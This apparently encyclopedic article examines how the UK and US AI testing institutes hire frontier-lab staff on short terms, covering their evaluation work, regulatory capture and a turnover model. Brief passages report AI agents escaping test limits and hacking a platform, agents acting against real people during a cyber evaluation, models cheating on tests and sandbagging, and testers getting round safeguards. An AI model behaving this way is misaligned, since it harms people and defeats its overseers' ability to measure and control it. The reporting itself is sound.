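# Short-term industry hires at AI oversight bodies: technical expertise, capture and institutional memory

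## AI oversight bodies and the terms on which they hire

AI oversight bodies are government organisations that examine the most capable artificial intelligence models and the companies that build them, known as frontier labs. Two of the best known are the AI Security Institute in London and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both test models from labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are unusual among oversight bodies because much of the skill they need exists mainly inside the companies they oversee. Both have recruited people who used to work at those companies, often for a limited period.

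### What the institutes do

The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, officials and researchers. An evaluation is a systematic set of tests. Staff might measure how much a model can help with a cyberattack or dangerous biological work, or they might try to get round its safeguards as a determined user would.

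The institute runs such tests before and after a model's release. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The American centre does similar work with more emphasis on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. The centre also assesses foreign systems, including Chinese models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained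 model). It needs no agreement to test those, since anyone can download them, but it depends on the company's consent to test an unreleased American model.

Neither institute can compel much. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations were not meant to be pass-or-fail tests. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. When asked in the Lords that October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's scientific research. In a later Commons exchange recorded in Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that pre-release analysis had not stopped the Grok model from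 producing over three million sexualised images. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked the new AI minister whether he still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

The American arrangement is voluntary too. Labs "partner with CAISSI on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's newest name. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a wider voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it.

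The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow the Commission to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

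This difference affects the form improper influence could take. An enforcement official can do a company a favour worth a great deal of money by dropping a case. Testers in London and Washington don't bring cases, so their leniency would have to be less obvious, such as an easier test, a dangerous capability left off the list, or a finding softened before it reaches ministers. A company that dislikes its treatment can also offer less access next time, which would put pressure on an institute even if none of its staff had ever worked in industry.

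### Names, budgets and parent departments

The British institute has changed its name and its parent department once each. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a Commons committee that he had announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Andy Burnham's government broke up that department in July 2026. Responsibility for the institute then passed to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, issued two days later, placed it specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

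In a description written before the move, the institute (AISI) gives its budget as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100. The founding paper included a promise of annual funding for the rest of the decade, on condition that the institute could show it still needed the money.

The American body has had three names, beginning with the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the date NIST gives, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) still called it "recently renamed" in late October. The new name matches a government-wide switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand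 to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST lists six teams, describes them as small and gives no headcount. The centre formally reports to NIST's director, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office as well. A legislative text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would require the commerce secretary to set up an AI centre at NIST under another new name. Establishing the centre in statute would make it harder for a secretary to rename or dissolve it unilaterally.

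The Commerce Department's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps that role, along with the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The same small office therefore tests the companies, serves as their main contact in government and defends their interests abroad. Some of its closeness to industry is official policy and can't be attributed to whom it hires.

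### Capture, the revolving door and institutional memory

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to put the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hope for a job at one of the firms, depend on them for information, or have come to share the industry's view of its problems. The institutes are not strictly regulators, but the idea applies to any public body that is supposed to judge companies independently.

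The revolving door is the movement of people between an overseer and the firms it oversees, in either direction. Such moves do not prove capture, which is a claim about conduct. People hired from industry can be an overseer's toughest examiners because they know where to look. The worry is still understandable. In its September 2026 letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking up a senior role at Anthropic.

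Institutional memory is what an organisation can still use of its past work, whether it lies in records, tools, routines or people. At a testing institute, some of it survives when staff leave, such as Inspect, the software framework for evaluations that AISI built and released openly. Knowledge that was never recorded can be lost. If an engineer works out that a model scored badly only because the test environment kept crashing, but never writes this down, her successor may have no reason to distrust the score.

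### The routes in

People can join these bodies by several routes, and the route determines whom they answer to and what happens when they leave. The table lists the usual terms of each route, though individual agreements vary.

| Route | Employer during the posting | Who pays | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | The government | The government | When the person resigns or retires, or the government dismisses them |
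| Term appointment | The government | The government | On a fixed date, unless the agency extends it |
| Secondment | The sending organisation | The sender, the host or both, by agreement | On an agreed date, normally with a return to the sender |
| Guest researcher | The home institution | Usually the home institution or a grant | When the agreement with the host runs out |
| Fellowship | The host, the funder or the home employer, depending on the scheme | The funder or the host | At the end of the award |

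People often call any of the time-limited routes a "tour of duty", meaning a planned period of public service, usually one to four years, after which everyone expects the person to leave.

The clearest American example is a term post that CAISI advertised, before its latest change of name, for a member of technical staff on the team that assesses frontier models. The appointment "may be extended up to four years without further competition", though the notice gives no initial length. CAISI could also require a trial year, after which the job would end unless the employee received written certification that keeping them on "advances the public interest". The agency recruited under direct-hire authority, a fast track for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates that skips the rating and ranking of applicants. Successful applicants had to file a confidential financial disclosure within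 30 days and every year after that. By 30 September 2026 none of the centre's six teams was hiring, although one took part in a research associateship programme, a type of fellowship, run through the National Academies.

British terms are harder to establish. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) advertised for a research scientist on a temporary contract, loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months, and asked applicants to commit to at least a year. A second vacancy, on higher pay, was for the same length. Two more recent advertisements, AISI's *Misuse Red Team* notice (closing date 30 September 2026) and a research scientist vacancy under the institute's newer name, give no contract length. The usual length today is therefore not public, and the best documented figure is the one to two years advertised in 2024.

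In these notices, "secondment" mostly refers to moves within the public sector rather than from AI companies. The research scientist vacancy offers secondment to staff of accredited public bodies at arm's length from ministers, and loans to existing civil servants, who agree with both departments on the grade they will return to. Secondment from companies is also possible. The founding paper mentions "potential secondment arrangements" with AI companies and includes thanks to those that had already shown interest, without naming them. In 2024 the institute told applicants who did not meet the nationality rules that it might be able to second them from their current employer. AISI's careers page also mentions consulting contracts. "Fellowship" is used just as loosely. The old science department ran a fellowship scheme that Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*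 described as year-long secondments for 25 experts.

The British institute supplements civil service salaries to compete with industry. Most technical offers in the September 2026 notice fall between £65,000 and £145,000, which includes an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so someone on £145,000 receives a contribution of about £21,600, or 15% of total pay. A generous pension is a traditional reason to stay in government. This structure weakens that incentive for the people the labs would most like to hire back, and it suits short stays better than long careers.

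An agency can also borrow expertise without hiring. CAISSI developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with Scale AI under a joint research agreement. The government chose the subject, and Scale contributed its skill in building evaluations. The benchmark has 600 questions, and Scale has since run it on roughly 30 frontier models. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government must still analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which requires staff of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one.

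### Rotation, quitting and removal

A technical expert's departure from one of these bodies can be any of three quite different events, which commentary on turnover tends to treat as the same.

In planned rotation, staff leave at the end of a term that both sides knew about from the start, so the agency can recruit early, overlap old and new staff and require a handover. Someone who joined the UK institute in autumn 2024 on the advertised terms would have reached the end of their contract between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. Their absence now would not be evidence of low morale or a better offer from a lab.

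Employees who quit choose when they leave. They can quit a permanent post as easily as a temporary one, so permanent contracts alone do not guarantee continuity. People quit for reasons such as pay, frustration or more interesting work elsewhere, and an agency can address some of these.

Political removal happens when those in charge dismiss someone or push them out for reasons other than their work. The US centre's recent changes of director include a dismissal within days of hiring and a resignation some months later, a difference that would be lost by only counting departures. Political removal means that threats to independence can come from government as well as industry. Rules meant to keep former lab employees honest give no protection against a minister or a White House that dislikes a finding.

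An agency may decline to extend a term because an official has become inconvenient, and CAISI's certification rule would let it end a job after a year by doing nothing. To an outsider, either case would look like an ordinary expiry. A reorganisation can also put knowledge at risk, even if nobody leaves. During the break-up of the British science department, Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such changes take 12 months to settle, which he equated with three generations of frontier models.

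Most of the argument over short-term industry hires concerns the first of these events, because it is the only one that governments plan and write into the contract. They accept it because they doubt they could hire the same people on other terms. Does a testing body gain more from employing lab-trained experts for a few years than it loses in independence, if they expect to return to the labs, and in knowledge, once they leave?

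## What staff from AI companies add to technical scrutiny

People who have recently worked at a frontier lab are probably most useful to a testing institute for getting a model to perform at its best and spotting gaps in what its developer says about it. Scientists and security specialists often know more about other tasks. Both institutes have done demanding technical work while employing former lab staff, but nobody has measured how much those employees contributed.

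### What each step of an evaluation requires

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is the fullest public account of the process. It describes the tasks but doesn't say which kinds of staff perform them, so the case for lab experience rests mostly on what the tasks involve.

An evaluation begins with a negotiation over access. AISI wants both the version of a model that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to switch other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the institute chooses). Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers worry about the privacy and security of their systems, while evaluators need to keep their test questions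 hidden. A developer that had logged the questions could prepare its next model for them.

A recent lab employee will often know whether a helpful-only version of a model exists, which team looks after it and how much work it takes to share. An outsider may have to accept a company's claim that some form of access is technically impossible. The former employee's general understanding of how labs organise this work should stay accurate for years, although names and internal systems change within months. Conflict-of-interest rules may prevent her from working on cases involving her former employer, the company she knows best.

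To choose its tests, AISI starts with a way someone could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and works out which abilities a model would need to help them. This often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which an intelligence agency is far more likely to have than an AI lab.

Former lab employees are better placed to say which tests have become too easy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100% on individual network-attack tasks, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94%. Irregular measured a sharp increase overall, but evaluators could not have seen it from those tasks alone. Labs test every model they build, so their staff notice early when a test has stopped being informative, though this knowledge goes out of date with the next generation of models.

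Lab experience should matter most in elicitation, the attempt to draw out everything a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator handled it badly. Evaluators rewrite instructions, adjust settings, fine-tune the model and build a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and helps it through long tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how two weeks of staff work on one model's scaffold raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. To reach a 25% success rate, the model needed only about 13% as much data processing as with an unoptimised scaffold.

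Someone who has helped train a similar model knows the formats and tools such models are trained to use, and has a sense of when a model is failing for trivial reasons. Developers can pass on some of this knowledge, and AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the company team that knows the model best. An institute without such knowledge of its own would depend on that team to be thorough.

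Skill at elicitation also goes out of date fastest. On a public benchmark of software tasks, AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. In its latest tests, about a year later, the advantage was smaller, perhaps partly because the benchmark had become too easy. Experience of defeating safeguards goes out of date quickly too. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. For a model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a new method.

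Evaluators then have to interpret the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer through a flaw in the test has not shown the ability evaluators wanted to measure. Models can also score too low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some can do this when told to, and that its detection methods became less accurate when a larger model performed a complex task. A researcher who has spent years at a lab reading records of models at work may notice a shortcut or a broken tool that a newcomer misses. So may a good security tester, whose job is to look for unintended ways through a system. The habit of checking surprising scores remains useful even though particular quirks change from model to model.

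Finally, evaluators compare what they found with the developer's own account. Labs may present this as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice for its Model Transparency team, which closed in June 2026, listed reviewing safety cases before deployment decisions among the possible duties. Applicants for the scientist posts had to be able to "poke holes in safety claims". Anyone who has helped write a safety case has a good idea of which conclusions rest on a rushed test and what kinds of result a company tends to leave out. This knowledge of how organisations behave under a deadline probably stays useful longer than any technical trick, but a former lab employee must still be willing to use it against former colleagues.

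Tight deadlines make experience more valuable at every stage of testing. In AISI's 2024 scheme, light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the most intensive work takes several weeks. AISI tries to design its tests, decide how to score them and draft the report before it receives the model. Staff who have worked on a model launch at a lab can help write those plans, and good written plans make the institute less dependent on any one staff member.

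### What the institutes have produced

AISI says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Model Transparency notice also lists Anthropic. Neither source gives the number of alumni.

By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. The Trends Report, which brought together two years of results, found that the best models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and beat scientists with doctorates on open-ended questions about biology and chemistry. AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), said that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

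The work on safeguards is good evidence of skill, since the companies that built those protections had every reason to find the holes first. The Trends Report is weaker as public scrutiny because AISI chose not to compare specific models or developers. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the work or tell which company did badly.

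A year later the institute published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network that models try to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at a median cost of $429. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

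The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, but the setup error was a flaw.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for their cyber abilities, and AISI considered its own findings to support that rating. OpenAI applies the label if a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The institute was agreeing with a company that had already called its own model dangerous. It would be a harder test of the institute's independence if a company declared a model safe and the institute's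 evidence pointed the other way. Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, reporting that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since the evaluators used different targets, but the disagreement is close to OpenAI's threshold for "Critical".

The US institute's record is harder to judge. Its total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 measures activity, and an "evaluation" can be anything from a few days of automated testing to weeks of expert work. NIST says the institute's agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings, so some of the most important findings may never become public. In one published result, a joint assessment with the UK institute in July 2026 found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

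### How much credit former lab staff deserve

No published study compares evaluations by former lab employees with evaluations by other people. Access and computing power could explain much of what the institutes have achieved. AISI lists funding, computing resources and priority access to top models among its strengths, along with its staff. In 2026 it found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the ability that a test measures and how fast AI appears to be advancing. A well-funded team with no former lab employees might therefore find a capability that a less well-funded team of former lab employees would miss.

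Labs also hire selectively. An engineer who spent three years at Google DeepMind may do well in government because she is gifted, and she might have done equally well coming from a university.

In the case of Zero Energy, for example, former lab staff may have been essential to running the models well, or they may have had little to do with it. AISI credits the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, but that credit doesn't show where the team's members worked before. The outside contributors Constantin names are SpecterOps, a security firm that worked on the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design, and neither is an AI lab.

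Staff with lab experience did not prevent a serious incident at AISI in 2026, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and has since changed the security of its test systems.

An institute could test whether recent lab employees improve evaluations by giving two teams the same model, access, computing budget and deadline, with such employees on only one team. It could then compare how much each team got out of the model and how many errors it made. The gain of nearly 10 points from two weeks' work on a scaffold suggests that how a team sets up a model can measurably affect its performance. With only a few teams, though, the effect of lab experience would be hard to separate from differences in individual talent.

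Job notices give some idea of what AISI thinks it needs. For the Model Transparency posts, it sought expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience of frontier model research, and did not require employment at a lab. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* notice lists frontier labs as a useful background, along with universities, defence bodies, public health agencies and biotech companies. This is weak evidence because employers word such notices to attract a wide field, but AISI evidently expects to find competent people outside the labs.

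### Other sources of skill

Many academics know more than lab staff about experimental design or the science behind a particular risk. They usually lack practice with the most capable models, but this is less of a handicap than it used to be. Anyone with enough computing power can run and modify an open-weight model, and in 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. But experimenting with a downloaded model does not teach a researcher how a lab decides that a model is ready for release.

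Security agencies know about real attackers and can handle secrets, as in the National Cyber Security Centre's review of Zero Energy. In the United States, NIST reported in May 2026 that officials from several agencies gave CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and that evaluators from other parts of government could join its tests. These officials are much less likely to know how a developer trained its model or what it left out of its safety case.

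Independent evaluators are the closest substitute for lab experience, because testing frontier models is their main work. METR, a non-profit, developed the method that AISI used in the Trends Report to track the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Irregular worked with AISI on a study of computing budgets in cyber tests. These groups have drawbacks as substitutes for government staff. They too need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, some may depend on the labs for income, and governments can't easily share classified information with them. An institute that buys their work also needs someone who can judge its quality.

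An institute with staff from all these places could cover most of an evaluation. It would be most likely to miss things that a developer knows about its model but no outsider has thought to ask about, and this is where someone who recently worked for that developer is hardest to replace.

### Why the pay gap favours short service

Insiders are also the most expensive people to recruit. The UK institute usually offers no more than £145,000. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice of December 2025 offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does similar work, studying what AI systems can do and how to defend against them. A job-board copy of its *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* notice lists a salary of $350,000 to $850,000, and a copy of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* lists a minimum of $320,000.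 Copies of the cyber notice differ on whether the maximum is $485,000 or $850,000, so the lower figures are the safer guide. A listing for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) gives a flat $350,000.

These salaries all come from one company and exclude any shares. Even so, the lowest is about 1.6 times the top of the US institute's range. The UK maximum would be worth less than $220,000 even at $1.50 to the pound. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) recounted a complaint from Lynne Parker, a former US deputy chief technology officer, that private labs lure many experts with much higher wages.

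The pay gap matters much more over a career than over a short stay. An engineer who could earn $320,000 at a lab and accepts $195,200 from the US institute gives up about $125,000 a year. That is $250,000 over two years and nearly $1.25 million over ten, before counting promotions or shares. In return, staff do public service and, in Britain, get the benefits that AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* advertises, such as seeing several companies' models before release and doing research "without product pressure". Many people would accept that trade for two years, but far fewer would accept it for ten.

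Some of those benefits also fade, such as the novelty of working with unreleased models, while the salary gap persists and grows with each promotion the engineer misses. A planned return date also makes it easier to go back. A lab may hold her job open for two years but is unlikely to do so for ten, and she can return before her skills are out of date.

Academics have different financial incentives. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Someone on that pay would gain at least £13,500 a year by joining AISI at its lowest technical level. They would have no financial reason to leave after two years unless a lab offered them a job, which their experience testing frontier models would make more likely.

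## How length of service affects what an agency knows

Short terms help an institute recruit people who would turn down a career in government. But the institute then has to fill each post more often, wait while each newcomer learns the job, and manage with fewer staff who remember its earlier work. A simple model can suggest how large these drawbacks could be, though its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for either institute.

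### A model of terms and turnover

Suppose that each person serves for T months. A newcomer takes r months to become fully useful, improving evenly from nothing, so the agency loses half of that time (r/2). When the person leaves, the post stays empty for v months. One full cycle lasts T + v months and yields T − r/2 months of full work. Compared with an agency whose posts are always full of experienced people, working capacity is therefore:

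(T − r/2) / (T + v)

Suppose also that the agency staggers its terms, so that people come and go at a steady rate. At any moment its staff will have served anything from no time at all to T months, in equal proportions. The share of them who were already there m months ago is a rough measure of institutional memory:

1 − m/T, or zero once m exceeds T

Finally, suppose that everyone arrives straight from industry. The share of staff whose industry experience is less than w months old is:

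the smaller of 1 and w/T

The table sets r at 6 months, v at 4, m at 18 and w at 24. The longest term was two years in the UK institute's 2024 advertisements and four years under CAISI's notice. Eight years represents a long stay.

| Length of term | Working capacity | Staff who were there 18 months ago | Staff with industry experience under two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 75% | 25% | 100% |
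| 48 months | 87% | 63% | 50% |
| 96 months | 93% | 81% | 25% |

With these numbers, an agency loses seven months of full work each time a staff member is replaced, four while the post is empty and three while the newcomer learns. An agency on two-year terms loses seven months in every 28, and one on eight-year terms loses seven in every 100. Most of the improvement comes from extending terms from two years to four, which raises capacity by nearly 12 percentage points and more than doubles the share of staff who remember what happened 18 months ago.

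Once terms exceed two years, lengthening them also leaves fewer people with recent industry experience. The agency gains 7.5 points of memory for every 10 points of recent experience it loses. A 12-month term cuts capacity to 56% and leaves nobody who was there 18 months ago, yet by this measure the staff are no more up to date than on 24-month terms. In this model, an agency therefore gains nothing from a term shorter than the useful life of the knowledge it hires people for. If that life is one year rather than two, as it may be for skill at elicitation, the last column falls to 50%, 25% and 13%.

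Six months may be too short an estimate of the time new hires need to learn the job. Sasse (2019) wrote in *First degree churn* that most people become fully productive in a job after about a year. If so, capacity falls to 64% on two-year terms, but only to 90% on eight-year terms.

The four-month vacancy is also an assumption, but it is the one an agency has most control over, because it knows in advance when a fixed term will end. If each successor started on the day the predecessor left, capacity on two-year terms would rise to 87.5%, slightly more than the agency would get by doubling the term and keeping the four-month gap. Prompt recruitment would not improve institutional memory, though, because the new hire would not have been at the agency 18 months ago either.

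Percentages for a whole agency can also hide gaps in its teams. If a team has four people on two-year terms who started at random times, there is about a 32% chance that none of them was there 18 months ago. With four-year terms, the chance is about 2%. The US centre's teams are small, so it faces this risk in practice.

An agency loses more institutional memory through fixed terms than through ordinary resignations. If staff quit at a steady rate after an average of two years, some would leave within months and others would stay for five years or more. About 47% of the staff at any time would have been there 18 months earlier (the formula becomes e^(−m/T)). With fixed two-year terms, the figure is 25%, because the people who would have stayed longest have to leave.

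### When a whole cohort leaves together

A new institute that hires most of its staff within a few months, for terms of the same length, will also lose them within a few months. In the extreme case, everyone arrives and leaves on the same day. With two-year terms, average capacity over the cycle is still 75%, but the agency has no staff for four months, staff who are still learning the job for six, and a fully effective staff for 18. If a lab released a dangerous model during the four-month gap, nobody at the agency would be there to examine it. Nobody in the new cohort can remember what the agency was doing 18 months earlier until the last six months of the term, when everybody can. With four-year terms, the whole staff has recent industry experience for the first two years and nobody has it for the last two.

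American teaching hospitals go through a milder version of this every July, when the most senior trainee doctors leave, new graduates arrive and everyone in between moves up a level. Organisations in trouble tend to lose more staff, so a simple comparison can make turnover look like the cause of poor performance when it is an effect. The July changeover helps researchers avoid this mistake because its date is fixed by the calendar.

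Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, used records from about 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001 to compare the change from spring to summer in teaching hospitals with the change in hospitals that had no trainees. At major teaching hospitals, patients stayed 1.9% longer after the July changeover of trainees and deaths rose by 4.3%, or about 1.2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Both effects lasted roughly six months.

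Later studies give less reason to expect extra deaths, and the evidence for deaths is weaker than the evidence for delays. Celdir, Wehby and colleagues (2025), in *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients*, compared May with July in about 102,000 hospital stays from 2016 to 2019 and found no difference in mortality. Relative to other hospitals, stays at teaching hospitals became 3% longer, and 19% longer for patients with severe complications. Celdir and colleagues urged caution about that result, because stays at teaching hospitals had hardly changed while those elsewhere became shorter. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect*, on patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, found no significant change in deaths, although its range of uncertainty ran from 14% lower odds of death to 40% higher.

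Supervision may explain some of the variation. In Huckman and Barro's data, the fifth of major teaching hospitals with the most senior doctors per trainee had almost no rise in deaths after July. The evidence is thin because the difference was only marginally significant, and was not significant when they widened the group to the top third or the top half. These hospitals may also attract more capable trainees.

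Turnover could do less harm at a testing institute than at a hospital, because engineers from a lab already know their trade, unlike doctors in their first week. But the hospitals kept their senior doctors and nurses through the changeover, and an institute staffed entirely on short terms would have no long-serving staff to catch mistakes.

### What people leave behind, and what goes out of date

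The formula for memory counts people but not records or tools, so it understates what an agency with good files can still use. In *Civil Service World*, Allott described an official who left in 2011 and whose work survived only because colleagues could write to the official's personal email address.

Turnover harms some kinds of work more than others. Earlier research reviewed by Huckman and Barro found no measurable harm where firms had standardised and documented the work. In a laboratory experiment, turnover hurt groups doing simple tasks more than groups doing complex tasks that called for innovation, presumably because old habits are less useful when the problem is new. Huckman and Barro concluded that tasks requiring a moderate amount of innovation may suffer most. An automated benchmark is easy to hand over, and analysing a wholly new kind of attack may benefit from someone who has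 never seen the old ones. Working out why a familiar test has produced an odd score probably falls in between, so turnover may harm it most.

Staff also differ in ability, which the capacity formula ignores. To make up for the lost time, someone on a two-year term would have to be about 24% more productive than someone on an eight-year term. Because the labs pay so much more, the best engineer willing to come for two years could quite plausibly be at least that much more productive than the best one willing to come for eight. If so, the capacity column is a weak argument against short terms. The memory column is a stronger one, because even a brilliant newcomer has no memory of meetings held before she arrived.

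Knowledge also goes out of date when staff stay. An employee may remember every detail of a test from 18 months ago, but the model tested may no longer be in use. Her memory of how the developer responded to the findings is likely to be more useful. The last column has the opposite fault, because it counts only industry experience as a way to stay current. Staff who regularly test unreleased models keep some of their skills fresh without going back to a lab.

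### Evidence from governments

The British civil service has had high turnover for years, although most of its posts have no fixed term. In January 2019 the Institute for Government's *Moving on* estimated the direct cost at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, and judged the indirect costs to be higher. Several departments were losing a quarter of their staff each year, and the Treasury's welfare team and the housing ministry's homelessness team had changed almost completely within three years.

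With staggered four-year terms, a quarter of the staff leave every year, and with two-year terms, half do. The think tank found annual turnover of a quarter excessive in the worst departments.

The Institute for Government later corrected a statement that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average. That figure was the average time they had been in post so far. If everyone stays for exactly four years and start dates are evenly spread, the average person at any moment has been there for two. Measuring time served so far can therefore make completed stays look half as long as they are, and it would be easy to make the same mistake about an AI institute that is only three years old.

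The evidence that turnover caused particular failures is only suggestive. Sasse pointed to a farm payments scheme that had four leaders in three years and to Universal Credit, the reform of British welfare payments, which had five in one year. He put the waste on the two projects at close to £200 million. Frequent changes of leader could well have contributed, but people also leave, or lose their jobs, because a project is already failing.

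Much of this turnover was officials moving within government. Johnstone (2019), in *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*, reported that only around 9% of staff left the civil service altogether, while one in four left the Cabinet Office in 2017–18. A successor can more easily consult an official who has moved to another ministry than one who now works for a company that the institute tests.

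Turnover in the British civil service has since fallen. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded a drop from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25, including moves between departments, and said that recruitment freezes might explain part of the drop. Markson's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026) gave a rate of 6.9% for 2025/26, which appears to cover only people leaving the service. An institute on two-year terms would therefore lose staff several times as fast as the civil service as a whole.

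Research on Brazilian towns offers better evidence of cause and effect. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost re-election with towns where it narrowly won. Close elections depend partly on chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Towns that changed party replaced both managers and ordinary employees across many services. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher in these towns than in towns where the ruling party stayed.

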